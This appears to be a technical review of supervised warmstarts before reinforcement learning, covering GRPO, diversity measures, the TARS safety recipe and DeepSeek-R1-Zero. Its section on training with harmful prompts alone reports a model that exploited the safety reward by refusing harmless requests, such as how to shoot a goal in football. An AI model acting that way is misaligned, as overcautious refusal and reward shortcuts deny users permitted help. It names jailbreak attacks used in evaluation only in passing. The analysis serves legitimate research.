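# Supervised warmstarts before reinforcement learning: their effect on exploration and output diversity

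## What a supervised warmstart does before reinforcement learning

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. Pretraining on a very large body of text sets these probabilities, and developers then adjust them with further training, mostly by two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses token by token. Reinforcement learning (RL) samples responses, called rollouts, from the model, scores each one with a reward, and raises the probability of those that scored well.

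Many developers run a warmstart, a stage of SFT meant to prepare the model for RL. Many papers call this stage a "cold start", but a few use that phrase for RL without a warmstart.

The warmstart matters because RL can reinforce only the responses that the model samples. A warmstart can make the model more likely to sample rewarded responses, for instance by teaching it to reason at length or to put its answer where the grader checks for it. It can also make some responses too unlikely to be sampled, since it trains the model towards the examples and away from everything else. Exploration is the extent to which sampling during RL finds responses that earn rewards the model does not yet reliably get, and a warmstart may increase or reduce it. Developers can keep a warmstart light with a low learning rate, few passes through the data or early stopping, to try to make rewarded responses more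 likely without making many others too rare to sample.

### Three routes to a trained model

A developer can stop after SFT, run SFT and then RL, or run RL directly on the existing model. Direct RL drew wide attention in 2025 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by RL from a pretrained model. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes RL both with and without SFT. In some runs, a warmstart on responses to 6,000 prompts first taught the models to write out their thinking before answering. The "Zero" runs applied the same RL directly to two pretrained models. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of agents that search and read to answer questions, found that about half of the papers it tabulated skipped the warmstart. The rest reported steadier early training and faster convergence. The survey left the best length of a warmstart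 as an open question.

The open model family Olmo 3 allows a rough comparison because its developers released checkpoints from several training routes that start from the same pretrained model. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The "Think" models, which went through SFT, then preference tuning, then RL, kept 38% of the pretrained model's diversity, while the models that went straight to RL kept 93%. The gap is large, but it is weak evidence about light warmstarts because the Think models' SFT stage used about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teacher models. Some of the diversity that direct RL preserved also consisted of mistakes. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the direct-RL models answered 49–61% of questions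 correctly, compared with 93% for Think.

### What counts as a base model

Strictly, a base model has had only pretraining, but much of the literature uses the term for whatever model the experiment started from. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar et al., 2025) presents TARS, a recipe for training models to reason about harmful requests. Its "base model" is Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. The "base" in *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome* (Shen, 2026) is an instruction-tuned model that reads both images and text. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur et al., 2026) also starts from an Instruct model. By contrast, *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) starts from two coding models that had only pretraining.

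"No warmstart" therefore usually means no additional SFT. An instruction-tuned model has already been through SFT, so an experiment that runs RL directly on it tests whether a second round of SFT is useful.

Some pretrained models already answer questions before any supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several pretrained models 500 maths questions without any chat formatting. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time, whereas a model trained only to continue text would often continue the passage instead. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, and Liu and colleagues call it a nearly pure base model. One likely reason for Qwen2.5's behaviour is that its pretraining corpus, according to *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025), mixed web text with question-answer pairs generated by instruction-tuned models. The same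 paper reports that its form of RL, which used no answer key, worked directly on Qwen2.5 but failed on Llama 3 models without SFT first. However, in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used RL that rewarded correct answers, without SFT, to raise the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B's average score on maths benchmarks from 10.6 to 22.0.

### The supervised loss and where it leads

SFT adjusts the model to lower a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. For a prompt x and an example response with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

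L = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where π(…) is the probability that the model gives to the example's next token, given everything before it. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, a token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The sum equals minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole response. It reaches its minimum of zero only when the model gives that response probability 1, and then every other response has probability 0. A different response that is just as good counts for nothing.

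In *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) work through an example with four possible tokens, whose probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The third is the token in the training example. One gradient step raises its score in proportion to 0.8, the probability it still lacks, and lowers the other scores in proportion to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. With a step size of 1, the third token's probability rises from 0.20 to about 0.43. It is now the most likely token, so a model that always picked its top choice would reproduce the example. The next step still raises its score, in proportion to the missing 0.57, and the increases shrink to zero only as the probability approaches 1. Li and colleagues point out that the loss has no natural stopping point before then, and they and others have proposed supervised objectives that stop earlier.

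Training on several examples per prompt loosens the limit but doesn't remove it. If the data contain four distinct, equally weighted responses to a prompt, the loss is lowest when the model gives each a probability of 1/4. Entropy, the standard measure of spread, is −Σ p ln p over the possible responses. It equals ln 4, about 1.39 nats (the unit of entropy under natural logarithms), for this distribution and zero for a single example. The warmstart used by Kim and colleagues was close to this case, with four reasoning traces collected per prompt. Spread over a 400-token response, 1.39 nats averages only 0.0035 nats per token, because the preceding tokens determine almost every token except at the few places where the four examples differ.

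These are limits, and a model approaches them only with enough training. SFT begins from the starting model's own distribution, and each update shifts that distribution by an amount that depends on the learning rate. A light warmstart, with only a few small updates, therefore preserves much of the starting model's variety and adds little beyond what the examples bring. Aphale and Liu saved checkpoints at five points while training a 3-billion-parameter coding model on 5,000 problems. The average entropy of the model's next token fell from 0.227 nats after one epoch (one pass through the data) to 0.120 after 5.8 epochs, with a small rise between 2.9 and 3.8 epochs. Stopping early also meant lower accuracy on a single attempt, which was 0.151 at the first checkpoint and 0.187 at the last.

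The argument from the loss covers only the model's behaviour on prompts in the SFT data, but RL often uses other prompts. For example, the TARS warmstart contained only harmful requests, and its RL stage added harmless ones. How far the narrowing carries over to new prompts depends on how the network generalises, so it has to be measured.

### How GRPO learns from a group of rollouts

Most warmstart experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an RL method that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to DeepSeek's DeepSeekMath work.

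1. For one prompt, sample a group of G rollouts from the current model. Eight is a common number.
2. Give each rollout a reward. In mathematics this is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage.
4. Make the tokens of rollouts with positive advantage more likely and those of rollouts with negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage. A clipping rule restrains the size of each change.
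5. Sample new rollouts from the updated model and repeat.

In a group of eight rollouts with two correct answers, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes the correct rollouts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

If all eight responses are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update in step 4. The same happens when all eight are correct. Some versions of GRPO add a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. That penalty still has a gradient, but that gradient carries no information about which responses are better.

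How often does this happen? If each rollout is correct with probability p, independently of the others, all G succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a useful group is what remains:

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Success rate p | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 4% | 8% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 57% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 99% | over 99% |

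The formula is symmetric, so a prompt that the model solves 99% of the time is as unproductive as one that it solves 1% of the time. *DRIFT* (2026) accordingly treats success rates between 0.2 and 0.8 as the region where GRPO has a dependable signal. Aphale and Liu calculate that more than half of all groups give no gradient when the success rate is below 8.3% for groups of eight, or below 2.1% for groups of 32. For large groups, each doubling of G roughly halves this threshold. More sampling therefore helps with hard prompts, though it uses more compute, but it cannot help where p is exactly zero. Choosing prompts more cleverly cannot help there either, because it only moves the sampling to prompts where a gradient exists, as *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) notes. Prompts with success rates near zero are common. Qu and colleagues gave an instruction-tuned 4-billion-parameter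 model 32 attempts at each problem in a standard maths set for RL, and it solved fewer than half of the problems even once.

With graded rewards, the advantages in a group are seldom all zero, because a reward model that outputs a decimal rarely gives two rollouts exactly the same score. Ties are still possible. The TARS safety reward is 1 for any response that a moderation system scores below a fixed harm threshold, so eight well-formatted safe responses to a harmful prompt all get 1 and provide no further learning signal. Liu and colleagues show that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to groups whose rewards are nearly all alike. A lone success among eight rollouts has an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for each success in an even split. With graded rewards, the same division can turn a trivial difference in score into a full-sized update.

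### Two models with the same accuracy

Two models can both answer half of all prompts correctly in different ways. One might succeed with probability 0.5 on every prompt, while the other always succeeds on half of the prompts and never on the rest. On average, a test that takes one answer per prompt gives both models the same score, and a user who wants one answer has no reason to prefer either.

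Suppose two models both average 50% accuracy, but one solves every problem half the time, while the other always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. In GRPO with groups of eight, 99% of the first model's groups mix correct and wrong answers, which gives it a training signal. The second model gets no signal because each of its groups is either all correct or all wrong. RL has no correct answers to reinforce on the problems it fails, so its accuracy stays at 50% however long training runs.

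Real models lie somewhere between the two, and longer SFT can push them towards the second. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model on maths problems and sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K test question at successive checkpoints. Average accuracy rose throughout, while the success rates on individual questions clustered increasingly near 0 and 1. They attribute this to the model coming to put most of its probability on one answer per question, so that it almost always succeeds if that answer is right and almost always fails if it is wrong. The model had not trained on these test questions, which is evidence that the narrowing carries over to new prompts, at least those of the same kind.

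The two models differ in how much their rewards vary, which is distinct from how much their wording varies. The second model might write eight quite different solutions to a problem, but if all of them were wrong, they would give GRPO no learning signal. Researchers mostly rely on indirect measures to estimate how much room a warmstart has left for RL, and each of these measures can be misleading.

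### Measures of diversity and what they miss

Generation diversity is how much a model's responses to one prompt differ from each other. The easiest proxy to compute is **token entropy**, the average uncertainty of the next-token distribution. It is 0 nats when the next token is certain and 0.69 nats when two tokens are equally likely. Its value depends heavily on where one measures it, so figures from studies that measure it differently are not comparable. Shen averages it over the tokens of the model's own rollouts, whereas Aphale and Liu measure it at a single position, just after the prompt. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026), which studies agents that work in a computer terminal, reports it both on each model's own rollouts and on a fixed set that every model scores, because models also meet different situations in their own rollouts.

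High entropy can also be noise. Aphale and Liu retrained their most heavily fine-tuned model with label smoothing, which raises entropy by spreading a little of the target probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. After RL, the smoothed model solved at best 21% of problems within ten attempts, compared with 53% for the unsmoothed version. That was a single run, but Qu and colleagues saw something similar when they added an entropy bonus during RL. Entropy rose sharply, but the model could solve about the same share of hard problems as after ordinary RL.

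**Pass@k** is the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. For one prompt it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers usually estimate it by drawing n samples, counting the c correct ones, and computing 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 correct among 20, the estimate of pass@10 is 0.76. Pass@k distinguishes the two models above. At k = 8, the first scores 99.6% and the second 50%. It is therefore the closest of the common measures to what GRPO requires, although it keeps rising as p nears 1, where the signal shrinks again.

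Pass@k is a poor measure of variety. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, observe that for a given k it depends only on the probability that a sampled answer is correct, so it cannot distinguish a model with one way of solving a problem from a model with ten. They trained one instruction-tuned model by GRPO and, separately, by SFT on its own shortest correct answers. Pass@32 was 0.97 for both, but among correct solutions the share of distinct three-word sequences was about 15% lower after GRPO. The same limitation applies to a well-known negative result in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), which compared pass@k for RL-trained models and their baselines at k = 5 and k = 10 and found no consistent collapse of diversity. This is good evidence that the models could still reach correct answers, but weaker evidence that their solutions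 remained varied.

**Best-of-k**, the highest reward among k samples, serves the same purpose when the reward is graded. (Dang and colleagues use a similar name, Best@K, for the accuracy of an answer picked by a vote or a scoring model.) But best-of-k also rises with average quality, so if all of a model's responses improve by the same amount, its best-of-k goes up while its diversity is unchanged. Kim and colleagues offer best-of-8 on harmless prompts as evidence that their light warmstart preserved diversity, but their own figures illustrate this problem.

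| Learning rate of the warmstart | Average of 8 | Best of 8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.893 | 0.947 | 0.054 |
| 0.00003 (the TARS setting) | 0.912 | 0.950 | 0.038 |
| 0.0001, with more epochs | 0.849 | 0.912 | 0.064 |

Of the three settings, TARS has the highest best-of-8 reward and the highest average reward, but the smallest gap between them. The heaviest warmstart has the largest gap. The gap is an imperfect measure of diversity, because rewards cannot exceed 1 and a high average leaves less room above it. Still, the results are at least as consistent with the TARS warmstart producing better responses as with it producing more varied ones.

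The remaining measures are calculated from the text. **Self-BLEU** scores each response in a set by its overlap in short word sequences with the other responses, then averages the scores. A lower value means more diversity. Other researchers compare responses using embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, or count distinct final answers, though that count can rise just because a model makes more kinds of mistake. Responses can become more varied in wording while becoming more alike in meaning. On a story-writing task, Karouzos and colleagues found that a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the pretrained Olmo 3 to 0.80 in the finished Think model, while the distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Self-BLEU is also based on word sequences, so it too can miss similarity in meaning. This is a particular problem in safety training, where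 Self-BLEU would rate eight differently phrased refusals as diverse, even though they provide no training signal for GRPO if they all earn the same reward.

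## The case for a short, early-stopped warmstart

Advocates of a light warmstart think some SFT is useful, because a model that never writes out its reasoning about a request gives RL no reasoning to reinforce. But a model trained for too long to copy a teacher writes much the same reasoning every time, so RL has little variation to select from. On this view, SFT should teach the form of the behaviour and stop before the model strongly favours one version of it, so that RL can then reinforce the versions that get higher reward.

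Kim and colleagues make this argument for safety training in their work on TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety), presented at NeurIPS 2025. The conference abstract describes the same method as the July 2025 preprint, with small wording changes such as no longer calling the recipe "effective".

In one study, researchers first trained a small model on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, for six epochs at a learning rate of 0.0001. The small model learned what the researchers call strong cognitive behaviours for safety, but after RL it offered only a narrow range of compromises between resisting harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The researchers blamed overconfident reasoning, so they cut the learning rate to 0.00003 and stopped after three epochs. The new checkpoint reasoned less well, but RL from it gave better results.

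Meta came to a similar view with far larger models. Its announcement of Llama 4, quoted in technical notes titled *llama 4*, describes a new training order: lightweight SFT, then RL, then lightweight direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. Meta's reason was that SFT and DPO "can over-constrain the model". *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), which gathers public information about the models, lists the same three stages. Meta's quoted remark does not include a measurement of the benefit.

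The case for using some warmstart is clearest when rewards are rare in RL. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* describes WebSailor, an agent that answers hard questions by searching the web over many turns. Its rewards were extremely sparse early in RL. In a direct comparison, the agent given a modest warmstart ended up performing far better than the one that went straight to RL, as one would expect from the way GRPO calculates its updates.

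In safety training, by contrast, an instruction-tuned model already refuses many harmful requests, and each refusal earns the full safety reward. TARS therefore uses its warmstart to get the model to reason about a request before deciding whether to answer.

### The TARS recipe

Training starts from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and proceeds as follows.

1. Collect 1,000 harmful prompts from three public safety datasets: 400 from WildJailbreak, 300 from Aegis 2.0 and 300 from SafeEdit. Have DeepSeek-R1 write four responses to each, with the reasoning before the answer. About 3,600 of the 4,000 responses remain after filtering.
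2. Train the starting model on these responses for three epochs at a learning rate of 0.00003.
3. Assemble 2,000 prompts for RL. A fraction λ of them are harmful. The rest are harmless, half of them ordinary requests and half ambiguous ones that merely sound harmful.
4. Run GRPO, scoring responses to harmful prompts for safety and responses to harmless prompts for helpfulness.

With λ = 0.3, for example, the RL stage uses 600 harmful prompts, 700 ordinary ones from the UltraFeedback dataset and 700 ambiguous ones from OR-Bench. Kim and colleagues trained a separate model at each of five values of λ, from 0.1 to 0.9. A larger λ gives a safer model that also refuses more harmless requests.

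The pool of harmful RL prompts included 800 generated by attacking the warmstarted model itself. An automated search rewrote prompts across ten kinds of risk and twelve styles, such as slang and role play, and kept the most effective ones. The model is likely to respond safely to such prompts only some of the time, which suits GRPO.

The safety reward is the moderation system's pass-or-fail score, and the helpfulness reward is a graded score from a general-purpose reward model. Kim and colleagues report that splitting the rewards this way increased exploration and widened the range of trade-offs the models could reach.

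The DeepSeek-R1 responses need not be perfectly safe, because SFT on them teaches the model to consider a request from several sides, and the safety reward later determines which conclusions RL reinforces. Kim and colleagues give an example from the warmstarted model. The prompt asked for a payday loan interest rate that would maximise profit without breaking the law. The response cited a legal limit of 36%, considered the borrower's ability to repay and the lender's costs, and then suggested charging 38% or 39%. The reasoning is long, repetitive and wrong, but it weighs the relevant considerations. If other rollouts for the same prompt respect the limit and the reward scores them higher, RL can favour them.

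Even before RL, the warmstarted model was slightly safer than the starting model and refused far fewer harmless requests, although all of its SFT prompts were harmful. Kim and colleagues suggest that the low learning rate led to more varied and exploratory reasoning. Another possibility is that DeepSeek-R1's responses were less likely to be refusals than the starting model's own.

### Why training on harmful prompts alone failed

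The RL stage initially used only harmful prompts and the safety reward. The average reward rose to 0.9993 while the average response shrank to about 348 tokens. The resulting model also refused harmless questions. For example, it declined to explain how to shoot a goal in football, reasoning that the instructions might help someone injure another player.

A short refusal nearly always earns the full safety reward, whereas a longer response has more room for something the moderation system might flag. GRPO therefore pushes the model towards refusing. Once almost every rollout is safe, the reward gives the model no incentive to return to longer reasoning. Training also includes no harmless prompts, so the model is not penalized for refusing them.

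Kim and colleagues found that the model had settled on the shortest kind of reasoning in its warmstart data. In an extreme case, some warmstart examples had an empty reasoning section, and after RL the model refused without reasoning. This is good evidence that the warmstart affects which behaviors RL can find. It also complicates the case for diversity, because a varied set of examples can include a shortcut, which RL will reinforce if the reward allows it.

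Mixing in harmless prompts fixed the problem, because refusing a harmless request gets a low helpfulness score. The model trained with λ = 0.5 answered the football question at length. More harmless prompts led to longer reasoning, and adding the ambiguous ones reduced refusals without making the models less safe. Kim and colleagues also applied the helpfulness reward to harmful prompts, which gave a similar trade-off between safety and refusal, but over a narrower range.

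### How well the trained models resisted attacks

Kim and colleagues tested safety on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, under four attacks (GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and PAP). They tested for excessive refusal on XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. For each training method, they plotted safety against willingness to answer at the five values of λ. TARS had the best trade-off, ahead of further SFT, DPO and RL without reasoning. The 1.5-billion-parameter TARS models also had a better trade-off than the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

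The models reasoned for different lengths depending on the request. On a separate set of harmful requests, the λ = 0.5 model used about 290 tokens of reasoning on requests to generate hate speech, which are easy to recognise, and 457 on those seeking potentially unqualified advice. The model also maintained its general ability. It sometimes beat its starting model on two benchmarks of science and mathematics questions, and it lost little on a third, MMLU-Pro.

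The attacks also tested whether each model kept to the reasoning format taught in the warmstart. Under GCG, 69% of the TARS model's responses closed their reasoning section properly, compared with 92% for the model that had further SFT. But among properly formatted responses, the TARS model resisted 93% of GCG attacks and 94% of PAIR attacks, compared with 83% and 73% for the SFT model. Further SFT seems to have made the format more robust to GCG without making the answers as safe as the TARS model's.

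These results support the recipe as a whole, but they are little help in deciding how long a warmstart should be. The SFT comparison started from the same warmstarted checkpoint and used further SFT instead of RL, at a learning rate of 0.0003, ten times that of the TARS warmstart. It shows that SFT is a poor substitute for RL here, which could be true whatever the length of the warmstart. The safety gains may also be limited in scope. *RAPO* (2026), which proposes a competing method, argues that TARS and similar methods offer limited protection against attackers who adapt, because they do not explicitly address generalisation across attacks of different complexity.

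### The warmstart ablation

The direct evidence for a light warmstart is an ablation in which Kim and colleagues varied only the warmstart. They tried three versions, ran RL from each resulting checkpoint, and compared the trade-offs between safety and refusal.

| Learning rate | Epochs | Relative amount of training | Fit to the SFT data | Trade-off after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 3 | 1 | Underfits | Worst |
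| 0.00003 (TARS) | 3 | 3 | Between the two | Best |
| 0.0001 | 6 | 20 | Overfits | Middle |

The relative amount of training is the learning rate multiplied by the number of epochs, a rough measure of how far the updates could move the model. The run with the most training overfitted, as its held-out loss rose while its training loss kept falling. The TARS setting gave a wider range of trade-offs than either alternative, with fewer refusals.

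Of the three runs in the ablation, the one with the lightest warmstart did worst. The ablation therefore supports a moderate amount of SFT rather than as little as possible. The TARS setting is light only compared with the heavy one.

The ablation also cannot show that early stopping helped. The heavy run had both a higher learning rate and more epochs, so either could have caused its poorer result. A run at a learning rate of 0.00003 for six epochs, or at 0.0001 for three, would separate the two effects. The two lighter runs give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in learning rate, and the one with the higher rate, and therefore heavier training, did better.

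The choice of RL prompts may also have introduced bias. Of the 2,000 harmful prompts in the pool, 800 came from attacks on a warmstarted model. If all three runs used prompts found by attacking the TARS checkpoint, those prompts would have targeted its particular weaknesses and given its RL stage an advantage.

The ablation also covers only one small model. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues released a larger version trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with λ = 0.5, but their description of it in *TARS-7B* doesn't compare warmstarts, so the best setting at 7 billion parameters is unknown. A larger model might need less SFT to pick up the habit of reasoning, or it might memorise 3,600 examples sooner.

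### Whether diversity explains the result

Kim and colleagues attribute the success of the middle setting to diversity. They present this as a finding on their project page, but in the paper's appendix they treat the link to better exploration as a hypothesis. To test it, they compared the three checkpoints' average and best-of-8 rewards on the harmless RL prompts before running RL.

Best-of-8 is a doubtful measure of diversity because it rises with average quality. A stricter test is whether any of these measurements would have predicted how the three runs ranked after RL.

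| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off after RL | 0.00003 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| Best-of-8 before RL | 0.00003 (0.9496) | 0.00001 (0.9470) | 0.0001 (0.9122) |
| Average of 8 before RL | 0.00003 (0.9118) | 0.00001 (0.8931) | 0.0001 (0.8486) |
| Best minus average | 0.0001 (0.064) | 0.00001 (0.054) | 0.00003 (0.038) |

None of the measures would have predicted the order of the three runs after RL. Best-of-8 picks the right winner, but a random guess would do so a third of the time. It puts the other two in the wrong order, since the heavy run beat the lightest after RL. The average score makes the same predictions and separates the top two runs by 0.019, compared with 0.003 for best-of-8. If the best-of-8 result is evidence that diversity matters, the average is at least as good evidence that quality does.

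The difference between the best and average reward is a closer measure of spread, but the TARS run ranks last on it. Even allowing for the ceiling on rewards, these figures are no evidence that the TARS checkpoint produced more varied responses than the heavy one.

The quality of the starting point doesn't fully explain the ranking either. If RL simply preserved the advantage of a more helpful starting point, the lightest run should have beaten the heavy one. One possible explanation is that the lightest run had not yet learned to reason well about harmful requests. These measurements can't test this, because they cover only harmless prompts, while the warmstart used only harmful ones. They also don't measure variety on harmful prompts, where the model has to learn the safety half of the trade-off.

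*OPD Before RL* (2026) offers a more direct test, because it varied the diversity of the SFT data while keeping the rest of the SFT stage the same. A 32-billion-parameter teacher wrote four responses to each of 4,500 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with detailed marking criteria. In one condition the teacher sampled responses conventionally, and in the other it sampled from a flatter distribution that let in less likely words. Training on the more varied responses raised the student model's token entropy, but after 200 steps of RL its training reward was 0.709, compared with 0.711 for the student trained on the conventional responses.

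This is a single comparison early in RL, and the extra entropy may have come from noise in the teacher's wording rather than from different approaches to the question. Still, it shows that more variety in a warmstart's output doesn't necessarily help RL. A third student learned by on-policy distillation, which trains a model on its own responses to match a teacher's next-token probabilities. It had higher entropy than both SFT students and reached a reward of 0.776. But it differed from them in much more than entropy, so we can't tell whether diversity caused its lead.

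The TARS measurements do not support the exploration hypothesis over its rivals, and a developer could not safely use best-of-8 alone to choose a stopping point. The hypothesis could still be right, because two warmstarted models might differ in ways that matter to RL, such as how often they consider answering a borderline request, even if their helpfulness scores have the same spread.

### Evidence from other kinds of training

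A moderate amount of SFT also worked best in a mathematics experiment. *SPEAR* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on MATH, a set of competition problems, using part of the training data for SFT and the rest for RL, which combined GRPO with the paper's own method. It varied the SFT share in steps of 10%. A small share beat none, 30% gave the best final accuracy, and larger shares did worse. Unlike the TARS ablation, this experiment included a run with no SFT.

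*SPEAR* suggests that too much SFT made the model explore less, but a simpler explanation is that RL had less data. Problems used for SFT were not available for RL, so a model with 80% of the data in SFT had only 20% left for RL. That could worsen results even if the model explored just as well. The experiment shows how to divide a fixed set of problems, which many developers have to decide, but it does not isolate the effect of a longer warmstart.

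Researchers also have no common measure of how light a warmstart is. *SPEAR* uses the share of data, while TARS specifies a learning rate and a number of epochs. Aphale and Liu cite a 2025 study across hundreds of models in which extending SFT beyond two epochs worsened GRPO results. TARS uses three epochs, but the two findings need not conflict, because three epochs on 3,600 examples at a low learning rate can change a model less than one epoch on a large dataset at a high rate. A recommendation to stop after a given number of epochs is therefore of little use without the learning rate and dataset size.

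Even a very short warmstart can reduce a model's general ability. *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* (2026) adapted vision-language models, which take both images and text, to specialised domains. A warmstart of one-tenth of an epoch improved performance in the target domain but reduced general ability, and RL did not restore it. A full epoch improved target performance slightly more but reduced general ability further. With image captioning as the target, the score on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, dropped from 0.5122 to 0.4522. TARS showed no comparable loss on its three general benchmarks, so the risk seems to depend on the data and the model as well as the length of training.

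Selecting the right RL prompts can also keep rewards varied, without a lighter warmstart. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) warmstart their safety models on harmful prompts too, but with responses that all follow one pattern: assess the request, identify the intent, justify the judgement, refuse, and redirect the user to something safe. They then sample several responses to each candidate RL prompt from the warmstarted model, discard the prompts it already handles well, and favour those of moderate difficulty. They accept some narrowing from SFT and choose RL prompts on which the rewards still differ.

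### The missing comparison with direct RL

Every trained model in the TARS comparisons had a warmstart. The models trained with further SFT and with DPO started from the same warmstarted checkpoint as TARS, and the model trained by RL without reasoning was warmstarted on DeepSeek-R1's answers with the reasoning removed. Kim and colleagues compared the warmstarted model with the original Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct only before RL, so their experiments cannot show whether the warmstart was necessary or how much it contributed to the final result.

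The run with the lightest warmstart is the closest substitute for direct RL, and its poor result is only weak evidence that skipping the warmstart would have been even worse. A model that has half learned a new way of reasoning could be a worse starting point than one that keeps its original habits, in which case performance would dip before rising as the amount of warmstarting increased. *SPEAR* found no such dip in mathematics at steps of 10%, but its rewards check a final answer, whereas a refusal with no reasoning behind it can satisfy a safety reward.

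One could test whether the warmstart is necessary by running the same GRPO stage directly on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with the same prompts and rewards and an instruction to reason before answering. If that model learned to reason about borderline requests, the warmstart would only be saving RL steps. The warmstart would be providing something that RL alone could not produce if the model instead drifted into short refusals, even with harmless prompts in the mix.

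## The case for running reinforcement learning without a warmstart

The TARS experiments did not include running RL directly on the starting model, an approach some researchers think is often best. These researchers accept that RL can reinforce only what the model samples, but object that SFT replaces the model's own attempts with someone else's. *Learning While Staying Curious* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual result of SFT as an overconfident model that leaves RL "a narrowed solution space to explore". It proposes a different supervised objective, whereas advocates of direct RL drop the supervised stage.

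Human-written solutions may also be worse to learn from, because people usually write up the finished solution without the false starts and checking. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) argues that SFT "may impede" exploration because human-written responses often leave out reflection and verification. On this view, a shorter warmstart reduces the harm but doesn't remove it, while a model trained by RL alone can develop whatever way of reasoning earns the reward.

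Lost variety and bad habits should affect test results differently. A model that has lost variety but kept its skill should do about as well as before on single attempts but worse on pass@k when k is large, while one that has learned a worse way of reasoning should do worse on both.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025, showed that direct RL could produce a strong reasoning model. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and ran GRPO on mathematics, coding and logic problems whose answers a program could check. DeepSeek used a prompt template with instructions to write the reasoning in one pair of tags and the answer in another. The reward weighted correct answers and correct formatting equally, and it did not depend on how the model reasoned. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, or about 5.3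 million rollouts over the 10,400 steps.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the majority answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. DeepSeek's original report gave a lower final single-attempt score of 71.0%, as does *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of efforts to reproduce the work. Over the course of training, the responses grew to thousands of tokens, and the model increasingly went back over its steps and tried alternatives. At one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when doing so.

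R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Its RL had covered only reasoning problems, so it was also weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek-R1, the finished model, was trained with a supervised stage first and several stages after it. It scored only slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME (79.8%) but far higher on IFEval, which tests instruction following (83.3% vs. 46.6%). ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, nevertheless judged R1-Zero "significantly more important than R1" because its training removed the need for human examples.

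R1-Zero is good evidence that a very large model can do without a warmstart, but much weaker evidence that a warmstart would have held the model back. Guo, Yang and colleagues call the second claim a hypothesis in the main text of their paper, although they say in an appendix to the preprint that the study demonstrates it. DeepSeek compared R1-Zero with warmstarted models, but the RL stage for those models also rewarded keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the warmstart.

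DeepSeek-V3-Base had also seen a lot of reasoning before RL began. Its pretraining data included a large amount of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek noticed that some web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1* credits this exposure with the model's ability to produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. Skipping SFT avoided a period of concentrated imitation, but the model had still learned from others' solutions during pretraining.

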